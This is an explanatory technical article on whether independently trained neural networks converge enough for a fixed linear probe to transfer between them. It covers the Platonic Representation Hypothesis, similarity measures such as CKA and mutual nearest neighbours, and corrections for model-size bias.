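# Does scale make independently trained networks similar enough to share a fixed readout?

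## Fixed readouts and what they need from a second network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. The activations of one layer form a vector h with one coordinate per unit, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Nobody decides in advance what the coordinates will mean. That depends on the random weights the network starts with and on the small adjustments training makes to them until the outputs are good.

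The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with different weights and, usually, about the same accuracy. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that the representations of such networks resemble each other, and that even networks of quite different kinds converge on one shared representation as scale grows. In this literature, "scale" can mean model size (the width of the layers, their number, or the parameter count) or the training data and computing power that tend to grow with it. Huh and colleagues name model size together with the diversity of data and tasks.

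If the conjecture is right, a rule written for one network's activations might work unchanged on another network. Whether it does depends on the rule and on what "resemble" means.

### Kinds of readout

A readout is a rule that turns activations into a score. Most readouts in this field are linear probes, which compute

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight per unit, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b shifts that sum up or down. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records h for each, and fits w and b so that inputs with some property score high and the rest score low. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fit probes on a language model's activations, some to predict which answer to a multiple-choice question is correct and others to predict whether a separate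 safety classifier will rate the model's reply unsafe. Developers already use probes to detect misuse of models deployed to the public.

The same formula can produce a reward. Training then changes the network in whatever way raises the score.

Readouts differ in how much their designers know about the network that will receive them. A preset readout is one that designers want to specify before the network exists. *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an AI that should value trees. Its designers would like a utility function that counts the trees in the AI's learned model of the world. Before training, they do not know which units will carry the concept of a tree, or in what form, so they cannot write down w.

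A researcher fits a frozen probe's w and b on network A, where labels are available, and applies them unchanged to network B. This can work very well when B descends from A. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports such a test on four base models and their distilled successors, which had been trained further on another model's outputs. On XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the successors, the scores changed by about 0.01 at most. Networks with no common ancestor may differ in width. The models that Bakker and Louizos study range from 2,048 to 4,096 units, and a w with 2,048 entries cannot be multiplied with an h with 4,096. Even when the widths match, the coordinates may mean different things in the two networks.

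An assisted readout requires an extra step on B. The researcher may describe every input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, that both networks process. Other options are to fit a map between the two networks' activations or to collect new labels on B and refit the probe. Only preset readouts and frozen probes are fixed readouts in the strict sense that they are applied to a new network's activations without refitting.

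### Origins of the question

Research on "convergent learning" tests whether separately trained networks learn the same features. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random initialisations. The copies reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but shared only some of their features. Some units had a near-perfect counterpart in the other networks and others had none. Groups of units covered the same subspaces, but along different individual axes.

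The other source is a puzzle about how the brain's innate drives, such as the wish to be liked, seem to respond to things each person has to learn to recognise. Turner argues that the genome cannot wire a circuit directly to a learned concept like death, because the concept will probably not form in a predictable place in the brain. The genome can wire circuits to signals from the retina, because their location is predictable. Steven Byrnes's *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2025) treats this as a symbol grounding problem, and his *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (2026) describes a person's learned knowledge as one large unlabeled data structure to which innate reactions must somehow attach. Byrnes tentatively proposes that simple innate signals train a learned predictor. For example, a newly hatched gosling needs only a crude detector of mother-like objects, which even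 a boot can trigger, to train a second circuit to recognise its mother.

### An example with three inputs

In this example, two networks have two units each and receive the same three inputs. The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so it reads only the first unit.

| Input | Activations in A | Activations in B | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
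| 3 | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 |

Every dot product is the same in both networks. The dot products of inputs 1, 2 and 3 with themselves are 4, 1 and 9, the dot product of inputs 2 and 3 is 3, and the remaining pairs give 0. Lengths, angles and distances all follow from dot products, so A and B match on those too. B is A rotated a quarter-turn clockwise. Yet the probe singles out input 1 in A and ranks it last in B.

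B contains the same information as A. The weights (0, −1) applied to B give 2, 0 and 0, the same scores as in A, but finding those weights requires examining B.

In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved that two sets of activations have identical tables of pairwise similarities exactly when one is a rotation of the other, with mirror images allowed. They also found that activations from different trained image classifiers lined up well, though not exactly, after a rotation, but showed no meaningful correspondence in their original coordinates.

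### Senses in which two networks can agree

Matching up to a rotation is one of several ways networks can be alike while their coordinates differ. The table lists these ways from least to most demanding. In it, R is the matrix of A's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and R′ is the corresponding matrix for B.

| Agreement | In symbols | Readout for which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
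| Same outputs | equal final answers | none that uses internal activations |
| Same neighbours | equal lists of the k nearest inputs | a vote among labelled examples that both networks process |
| Same information up to a linear map | R′ = RM, with M invertible | a probe plus a fitted linear map |
| Same distances up to rotation | R′ = RQ, with QᵀQ = I | a probe on anchor coordinates |
| Same units up to reordering | R′ = RP, with P a permutation | a probe plus a list of which unit matches which |
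| Same coordinates | R′ = R | a frozen probe |

A network's relational structure is which inputs are neighbours, whatever the distances between them. Its metric geometry is the distances themselves. A frozen probe depends on the network's native axes, the coordinate axes that its units define, and neither relational structure nor metric geometry specifies these.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges most of these senses in a hierarchy. Networks with the same units up to reordering also have the same distances, and networks with the same distances up to rotation also match up to a linear map. Sharing the same neighbours does not fit as neatly into this hierarchy. Stretching the second axis of network A by a factor of three moves the inputs to (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 9). This is an invertible linear map and loses no information,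 but it changes the nearest neighbour of input 2 from input 3 to input 1. Conversely, a gently bent copy of a representation may keep every neighbour although no linear map undoes the bend.

The same stretch leaves the network's outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights on the second unit shrink by a factor of three. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that any invertible matrix applied to the activations can be cancelled by its inverse in the following weights. So two networks can agree perfectly in their outputs and still differ in neighbours, distances, units and coordinates. They may even hold different information. For example, two classifiers may sort a set of photographs into cats and dogs identically while the activations of only one still encode the colour of the background. Klabunde and colleagues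 also point out that the outputs may agree only because the test inputs were easy.

Training a new probe on new labels requires the least of B. Its activations must encode the property in a form that a linear probe can read, but they need not resemble A's. A fitted map works only if the two representations agree up to a linear map, at least in the part the probe uses. If R′ = RM, then the weights M⁻¹w give the same scores on B that w gave on A, because RMM⁻¹w = Rw, but the researcher has to estimate M. Anchors make that estimate unnecessary but require B to preserve angles, which a rotation does and an uneven stretch does not. In the three-input example, if inputs 1 and 2 serve as anchors and each input is described by its dot products with them, inputs 1, 2 and 3 become (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) in both networks. Any probe on these new coordinates therefore gives equal scores in A and B.

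A frozen probe gets no such translation. It needs B to agree with A only along the one direction w, and the networks may differ freely in every direction that w ignores. This makes the requirement weaker for a single probe, but we can't rely on that for a probe that nobody has fitted yet. Even reordering the units can break a probe. Swapping the two units of network A makes w = (1, 0) return 0, 1 and 3, the same wrong scores as in B. Khosla and Williams (2023) stress in *Soft Matching Distance* that many different sets of unit responses produce the same geometry, and that the popular similarity scores do not distinguish between them.

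A preset readout needs even more, because whoever designs it must know the coordinates before training. But if every run arrived at the same coordinates, the designer could find them with one trial run, and the preset readout would become a frozen probe with the trial run as network A. Experiments with frozen probes are therefore relevant to both kinds of readout.

### mKNN, CKA and AUROC

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mKNN, is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all inputs. Huh and colleagues use k = 10 and about 1,000 inputs. With these settings, shuffling which input in one network is matched to which in the other would give an average score of about 1%, so a low score can still be well above chance.

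Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures agreement in metric geometry. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing networks. Shift each unit's activations so that they average zero, tabulate the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each network, and compute how well the two tables line up: 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated. For the shifted activation matrices X and Y, the formula is

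CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling but registers an uneven stretch. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way, because a score that ignores every invertible linear map becomes useless once a layer has as many units as there are inputs: it then rates all representations of full rank as equally similar. CKA also counts every pair of inputs. The similarity between an orange and Bill Gates, to use an example from Huh and colleagues, enters into CKA, whereas mKNN disregards everything beyond the nearest few neighbours.

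Networks A and B in the three-input example score a perfect 1 on CKA, and also on mKNN with k = 1 and ordinary distance.

A probe's AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random input with the property than to a random input without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If only input 1 has the property, the probe w = (1, 0) has an AUROC of 1 in A and 0 in B, where input 1 scores below both other inputs. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, but an alarm with its threshold at 1 would then go off for all three inputs. A high AUROC on a second network is therefore evidence that the direction w still works there, but not that b does.

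## The argument that larger models converge on one representation

### The claim

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the best-known reason for expecting separately trained networks to agree. According to Huh and colleagues, networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities, such as images or text, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall, and the training data correspond to those shadows. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" both stem from the same events in the world, so a network that learns enough from either kind of data should end up with a model of those events.

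Huh and colleagues compare representations through their kernels. A kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the vector of activations for input x. Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same if their kernels match on corresponding inputs. If an image model places a picture of an apple close to a picture of an orange, a text model should place the two words equally close. Individual units and axes do not enter into this definition. Networks A and B in the three-input example have identical kernels, so they would count as fully converged even though the probe w = (1, 0) fails on B. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the qualification explicit by restating the hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform".

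The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that all good networks represent the world alike, which Bansal and colleagues had earlier called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The second is that their shared representation reflects the statistics of the real world. A fixed readout requires only that the networks' representations agree, so it could transfer just as well between two networks that misrepresented the world in the same way.

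### Three premises and their objections

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should converge as they grow. One is that every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word of internet text already amounts to a very large set of tasks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) supports this premise by proving that two networks that agree on a task also agree on every simpler task derived from it. The limiting case is the task of reconstructing the whole input.

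However, networks with the same outputs can have different internal representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that in two-layer linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights ties the representation to the task, but good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs do not.

More data may not help either. Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) trained linear autoencoders, which encode an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. The second matrix can undo any stretch in the first, so the reconstruction error does not determine the amount of stretching. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or on neighbours, within preset tolerances, at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did in the limit of unlimited data.

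Huh and colleagues accept that models with equal outputs on the training data may still develop distinct internal representations, and they rely on a bias toward simple solutions to rule this out. They also limit their claim to systems that do many things well. Specialized programs, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

Huh and colleagues argue that model size matters because a small model may be unable to express the best representation. Two small models then learn different approximations of it, while two large ones can both learn the best representation itself. This assumes that there is only one best representation. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, note that in deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them) most of the solutions with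 the lowest possible loss do not match one another. A bigger model can express more solutions, so size alone could just as well make networks less alike. Huh and colleagues again appeal to simplicity, arguing that a bigger model can fit the same data in more ways but training will favour the simplest of them.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the simplicity bias. Huh and colleagues hold that deep networks tend toward simple fits and that this tendency strengthens with size. Part of the bias can come from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. They cite earlier work for the rest of the bias and don't test it themselves.

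Theory gives this premise some support. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights after each small random batch of data. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that it brings two deep linear networks to solutions in which every layer of one matches every layer of the other up to a rotation, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Shi and colleagues found that adding weight decay to autoencoders was enough to make pairs of runs agree reliably on distances with about 4,000 or more training examples. They also trained nonlinear image classifiers with weight decay on 250,000 images, and in all 96 pairs the low-dimensional features just before the output agreed on both distances and neighbours.

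These results depend on how the networks are trained. Without weight decay, the same autoencoders converged only if they started from very small weights or used one matrix for both encoding and decoding. Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways to break their result, and they attribute it to the randomness and irreversibility of training, which is different from a bias toward simple solutions. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) doubt that linear networks are a good guide to practical models. If every layer holds the same representation up to rotation and scale, depth contributes nothing, which is hardly true of models used in practice.

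Even a very strong simplicity bias may not determine a representation's coordinates. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which does not change when the representation is rotated. In the autoencoder, weight decay selects one kernel but does not favour any of the rotated representations that share it.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may be growing alike partly because the people who build them make similar choices. Researchers often want systems that reason like people, and they choose designs that run well on the available hardware.

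### What an idealised learner recovers

Huh and colleagues also propose a candidate for the shared kernel. They derive it for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. A camera turns each event into an image x, and a writer turns it into a text y.

The learner in this world is contrastive: it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn independently. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing observations a and b as a nearby pair, and P(a) and P(b) their overall frequencies. If a share p of the training pairs are nearby pairs, then the odds that a given pair is one of them are

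p · P(a, b) / ((1 − p) · P(a) · P(b))

The learner scores each pair by the dot product f(a)·f(b), and the best possible score is the logarithm of these odds. The logarithm splits the product into a sum:

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + c

The constant c = log [p / (1 − p)] is the same for all pairs. The other term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose red and orange each make up 10% of observations. By chance, (red, orange) would make up 1% of nearby pairs. The PMI is log 2, about 0.69, if the actual figure is 2%, and about −0.69 if it is 0.5%.

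The last step extends the argument to a second modality by assuming that each event has exactly one image and one text. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their matching texts do, so the PMI table is the same for both modalities. An image learner and a text learner therefore end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Events are discrete, and observations are deterministic and lose no information, so that anyone could recover the event from its image or its text.
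- The learner uses a contrastive objective of this particular family.
- It has enough data, and its training finds the optimum.
- Dot products of activation vectors can reproduce the PMI table, which is not possible for every table of numbers.

For the last of these, Huh and colleagues prove a sufficient condition, which they call "somewhat strict". It requires that distinct events never occur together more often than chance, that their PMI values lie in a narrow band, and that each event occur near itself often enough. Red and orange, which made up 2% of nearby pairs, violate this condition, though a table that fails it may still be expressible. Huh and colleagues also say that convergence does not require an exact match, and they present their derivation as one candidate among others for the shared representation.

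The assumption about observations is false for real images and captions. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They reply that two models should align only as far as their inputs share information. To test this, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer captions gave better alignment with vision models.

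Bangachev and colleagues raise four further problems. The PMI table may differ between datasets and modalities. The table would cover billions of data points, while real representations have at most about 4,096 dimensions, and nobody has shown that it can be compressed that far. Widely used contrastive models such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, adjust a temperature setting during training, and this changes which solutions are optimal. Finally, it is unclear what the result implies for non-contrastive models, which include most language models.

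Even two contrastive learners can end up with different kernels. Shi and colleagues compared two common contrastive objectives in a small artificial world where they could compute the optimum of each. With enough data, one learner recovers the true similarities and the other recovers an exponential function of them. Both rank all the distances in the same order, but the distances differ, and CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive.

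Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from small photographs, with the pixels in each pair at most four pixels apart. They computed the PMI between the colours and arranged them in three dimensions so that colours that often appeared together were close. They made similar maps from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All the maps roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour, though the researchers first had to align each one by finding the best rotation, shift, scaling and reflection.

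### The experiments of 2024

The main evidence in the 2024 paper comes from two comparisons, both using mKNN with k = 10. The first covered 78 vision models. Huh and colleagues counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They grouped the models by this count and measured the average mKNN within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. Models in the groups that solved more tasks were more alike.

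This trend relates similarity to competence and provides little evidence about size. Of the 78 models, 49 were ResNet-18s, which share the same modest size and design but were trained on different images, some of them synthetic. The weaker models may have differed from one another because they were trained on unusual data.

The second comparison was between language models and vision models, most of which had not been trained on each other's kind of data. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and checked whether images with similar representations had captions with similar representations. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they computed mKNN between all pairs of layers and kept the highest value.

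Alignment between language and vision models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. It was highest for CLIP, which had learned from captions, and fell when CLIP was trained further on image classification alone. Language models more closely aligned with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest mKNN score was about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. This is about 16 times the score expected from shuffled pairs at a single pair of layers, though picking the best of many layer pairs raises the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment "with major differences left to explain".

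The trend also depended on how Huh and colleagues measured it. With CKA it was very weak, even between models of the same modality, and it became clearer as they restricted the comparison to fewer neighbours. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, but Shi and colleagues point out that the hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, and neighbour overlap is much weaker than that. Later work, including *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrects these trends for model size and chance.

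If the premises are right, larger models and models trained on more tasks or modalities should also resemble the brain more closely, which brain recordings can test. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found general support for this prediction, most consistently for multimodal training. The studies conflict on size. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, but Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions and found that this advantage shrank or reversed. In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers fitted a linear map from model to brain, so these results concern information that a fitted map can extract.

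### Later accounts of what the models share

The PMI result describes the shared kernel as a table of co-occurrences. Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a list of attributes instead. In their account, each input has a small set of attributes (a photograph might have "dog", "grass" and "running"), and a network represents the input as a sum of one direction per attribute:

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise

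Here z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes x has, and it is the same for every model. The vector m holds the strength a given model assigns to each attribute, ⊙ multiplies m and z entry by entry, and the columns of A are that model's directions for the attributes.

If these directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two inputs depends mainly on how many attributes they share, so inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in every good model. Their exact distances can still vary between models because m, A and the noise vary. This would explain why the 2024 trend was clear for neighbours and weak for CKA.

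To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 representations from text, image and multimodal models and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here 32 to 128 out of 16,384. If the shared part is the list of attributes, the rewritten vectors should agree better than the originals. On mKNN with k = 10, the rewritten vectors usually did agree better, especially between models of different modalities. With k = 100 the overlap fell, which Bangachev and colleagues attribute to the agreement being local.

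They also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Disagreement was closely proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how sampling error normally shrinks with more data. This suggests that part of the disagreement is estimation noise, which more training data would reduce. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers still dispute whether the directions that sparse autoencoders find are the right units of analysis.

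For a probe, the important part of the formula is A. A linear probe for "dog" points roughly along one model's dog direction, and another model can represent the same attribute in a different direction.

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) predicts a narrower convergence. It argues that models arrange concepts according to the relations they learn between them, such as analogies, and that unrelated concepts may end up anywhere relative to each other. A kernel includes the similarity of every pair of concepts, related or not, so on this view parts of it would never converge.

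Philosophers' objections concern the word "Platonic". *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of kernels, but argues that they support only claims about relations between inputs. The shared kernel in the theory is a statistic of the data, and the mathematics does not require an ideal object behind it. The paper draws on Wittgenstein's later work to suggest that models converge on the way people currently use words and images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts a shared structure but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

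*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. An activation pattern that correlates with dogs may correlate equally well with "dogs or foxes".

These arguments don't change the measured similarities, but they matter for how long a readout would keep working. If models converge on current human practice, the representation they converge on will shift as that practice changes, so models trained a decade apart may not share a kernel even if each perfectly matches other models of its time.

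### What complete convergence would give a readout

If the hypothesis is entirely true and two large networks have identical kernels, they differ at most by a rotation, as networks A and B do. A probe on anchor coordinates would then carry over, but a frozen probe might still fail. If the kernels match only up to a constant, as in the idealised derivation, an anchor probe's scores would all shift by the same amount. Its AUROC would not change, but its threshold might need resetting. Someone would also have to find the right layer, because the 2024 comparisons report the best match among many pairs of layers.

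A preset readout would work no better than a frozen probe, because even a designer who knew the final kernel in advance would not know which units would encode which part of it.

The hypothesis also concerns only how networks represent events in the world, which is not everything a probe might read. Some of the probes that Bakker and Louizos study predict whether the network's own reply will be unsafe. Two models with the same kernel over prompts can still reply differently to the same prompt. If one reply is safe and the other unsafe, a probe that transferred perfectly would give both models the same score and be wrong about one of them.

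## How much of the measured convergence survives correction for model size

A similarity score can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Huh and colleagues found the 2024 trend by comparing models of very different widths and depths on about a thousand inputs. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that greater width and depth both raise scores. They propose a correction and use it to rerun the comparison of language and vision models.

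### Two ways in which size inflates a score

Suppose two networks of width d produce pure noise. For each of n inputs, every unit outputs an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The networks are unrelated, so their CKA should be 0. The formula gives something else:

- YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products of independent numbers, and its square averages n. The numerator ‖YᵀX‖² is therefore about d²n.
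- XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n each, which contribute dn² once squared. Its other entries behave like those of YᵀX and contribute about d²n. The total is dn(n + d), and YᵀY gives the same.

Dividing the first result by the second gives

chance CKA ≈ d²n / (dn(n + d)) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

The bias remains even when the networks are related. The table uses n = 1,024. In its third column, half of each unit's variance comes from a signal that both networks share, which would give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs.

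| Width d | CKA, unrelated networks | CKA, true value 0.25 | mKNN, unrelated networks (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

At width 4,096, CKA scores for related and unrelated networks differ by only 0.05. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the shared signal is. mKNN does not have this problem because its chance level, about 1%, does not depend on width.

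These figures assume isotropic data, in which the variance is the same in every direction, but real activations are not isotropic. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) examined two models in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The three strongest directions held 27% of the variance in a vision model of width 768 and 31% in a language model of width 3,200. In isotropic data they would hold less than half a percent. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, the formula still works if one replaces d with an effective dimension, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. This is at most about 41 for the vision model and 31 for the language model, so chance CKA on 1,024 inputs is below 0.04, compared with 0.57 for isotropic data of the same widths.

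The simple formula can greatly exaggerate the bias, but some bias remains in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that differed only in width, using the same 1,024 images each time, and found that the score shuffled data could reach rose with the models' total width (correlation 0.88).

The depth bias comes from reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, as the 2024 study did. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 80-layer models offer 6,400, and the highest of 6,400 chance similarities tends to exceed the highest of 144. The bias grows slowly, because the expected excess for M layer pairs is at most proportional to √(log M), which is a third larger for 6,400 pairs than for 144. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so there are fewer independent comparisons than pairs. Still, the highest CKA between simulated pure-noise models rose steadily as their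 depth increased from 2 layers to 128. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the width bias adds to the depth bias.

### Null calibration

The correction estimates what a given pair of models would score by chance and rescales the real score accordingly:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that each image goes with a random caption. Apply the same shuffle to all its layers, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and again keep the highest.
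3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times.
4. Sort s and all the shuffled scores into one list and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold t. With 500 shuffles, t is the 476th of 501 values.
5. Report (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

A perfect match still scores 1, and any similarity that shuffled data often reach becomes 0. In the example above, the related networks of width 4,096 have s = 0.85 and t of about 0.80, so the calibrated score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value. At width 256 it is 0.20 / 0.80, which is also 0.25.

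Shuffling destroys the correspondence between inputs but leaves everything else about the two models unchanged, including width, depth and uneven variance, so the method needs no formula for the bias. The search for the best layers has to happen inside each shuffle, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated every pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, deep models still scored higher.

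### Results for 204 pairs of models

They applied the method to 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, using the Wikipedia images and captions from the 2024 study. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the pairs' scores correlated with the capability of their language models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
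| Unbiased CKA (a formula corrects for the number of inputs) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (mismatch after the best rotation; 48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend for neighbours is evidently not a by-product of size, but much of the trend for distances is. Gröger and colleagues say the trend in CKA disappeared, which is accurate for unbiased CKA but overstated for linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so the fall in its correlation from 0.65 to −0.01 suggests that the search over layers had produced most of the trend that remained after that correction.

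These correlations describe growth in agreement, and a measure can show agreement that doesn't grow. After calibration, all 204 pairs still agreed more than shuffled data did on both CKA and mKNN. Distances in image models and text models are related, but it is doubtful that the relationship strengthens as language models improve.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours. To test whether networks also converge on how close those neighbours are, they used a version of CKA that replaces each dot product with exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is close to zero at distances well beyond σ. With σ = 0.1, most pairs of models did no better than chance.

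This test may have had almost nothing to compare. Koepke and colleagues report that the nearest neighbour among the 1,024 items has an average cosine similarity of 0.80 for images and 0.50 for captions. If the vectors have length 1, as in the 2024 procedure, these are distances of 0.63 and 1.0. With σ = 0.1, the exponential at those distances is about two billionths or less, so each input is effectively similar only to itself.

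### Separating neighbours from distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two respects at once: mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that a comparison of the two cannot reveal which difference matters. They added the missing combinations: a global measure that disregards distances, and versions of both measures that take distances into account.

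The global measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all inputs. Each input starts as its own group, and an algorithm goes through all possible links from shortest to longest, keeping only those that join two separate groups. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, and shuffled data would give about 0.2%. Unlike a list of nearest neighbours, a tree always connects separate clusters. If a collection contains fifty similar photographs of cats and fifty of trucks, the ten nearest neighbours of each cat may all be cats, but at least one link in the tree must join a cat to a truck.

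After calibration, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. Tree overlap and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it sounds. Unless distances tie, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. One such link can serve at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. Two models could therefore share most of their links and still disagree about the few that join distant groups. You et al. acknowledge that individual links are often short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

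To bring in distances, they give each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the distances between the two inputs in models A and B, each divided by a typical large distance in the same model. A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

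| Strictness | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because any mismatch lowers the score more under a stricter rule. A uniform mismatch of about 17% would be enough to produce the 85.6% in the first row. It matters more whether larger models still agree better once distances count. You et al. ranked the models within each family by size and correlated this ranking with alignment. Shrinking all scores equally would not affect this correlation. For language models, the average correlation was 0.91 for neighbours alone, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.38 at τ = 0.1. For vision models, the correlation fell more slowly, from 0.76 for neighbours alone to 0.71 at τ = 0.1 and 0.36 at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001. Each family has only three to five models, so the individual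 figures are rough, but the decline was statistically significant for both kinds of model and for both measures.

The contrast between neighbours and distances is thus better supported than the contrast between local and global. At moderate strictness, the neighbour and tree measures weakened to almost the same degree, and the same happened when You and colleagues replaced distance with cosine similarity or images with videos.

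### More data and newer language models

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is about 1% of the collection, which is not very local. In a collection this small, the nearest neighbour of a photographed car may be the only other car. Koepke and colleagues argue that with millions of items to choose from, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose while the language model's is a caption about the same type of car, so the two don't match even though both are sensible.

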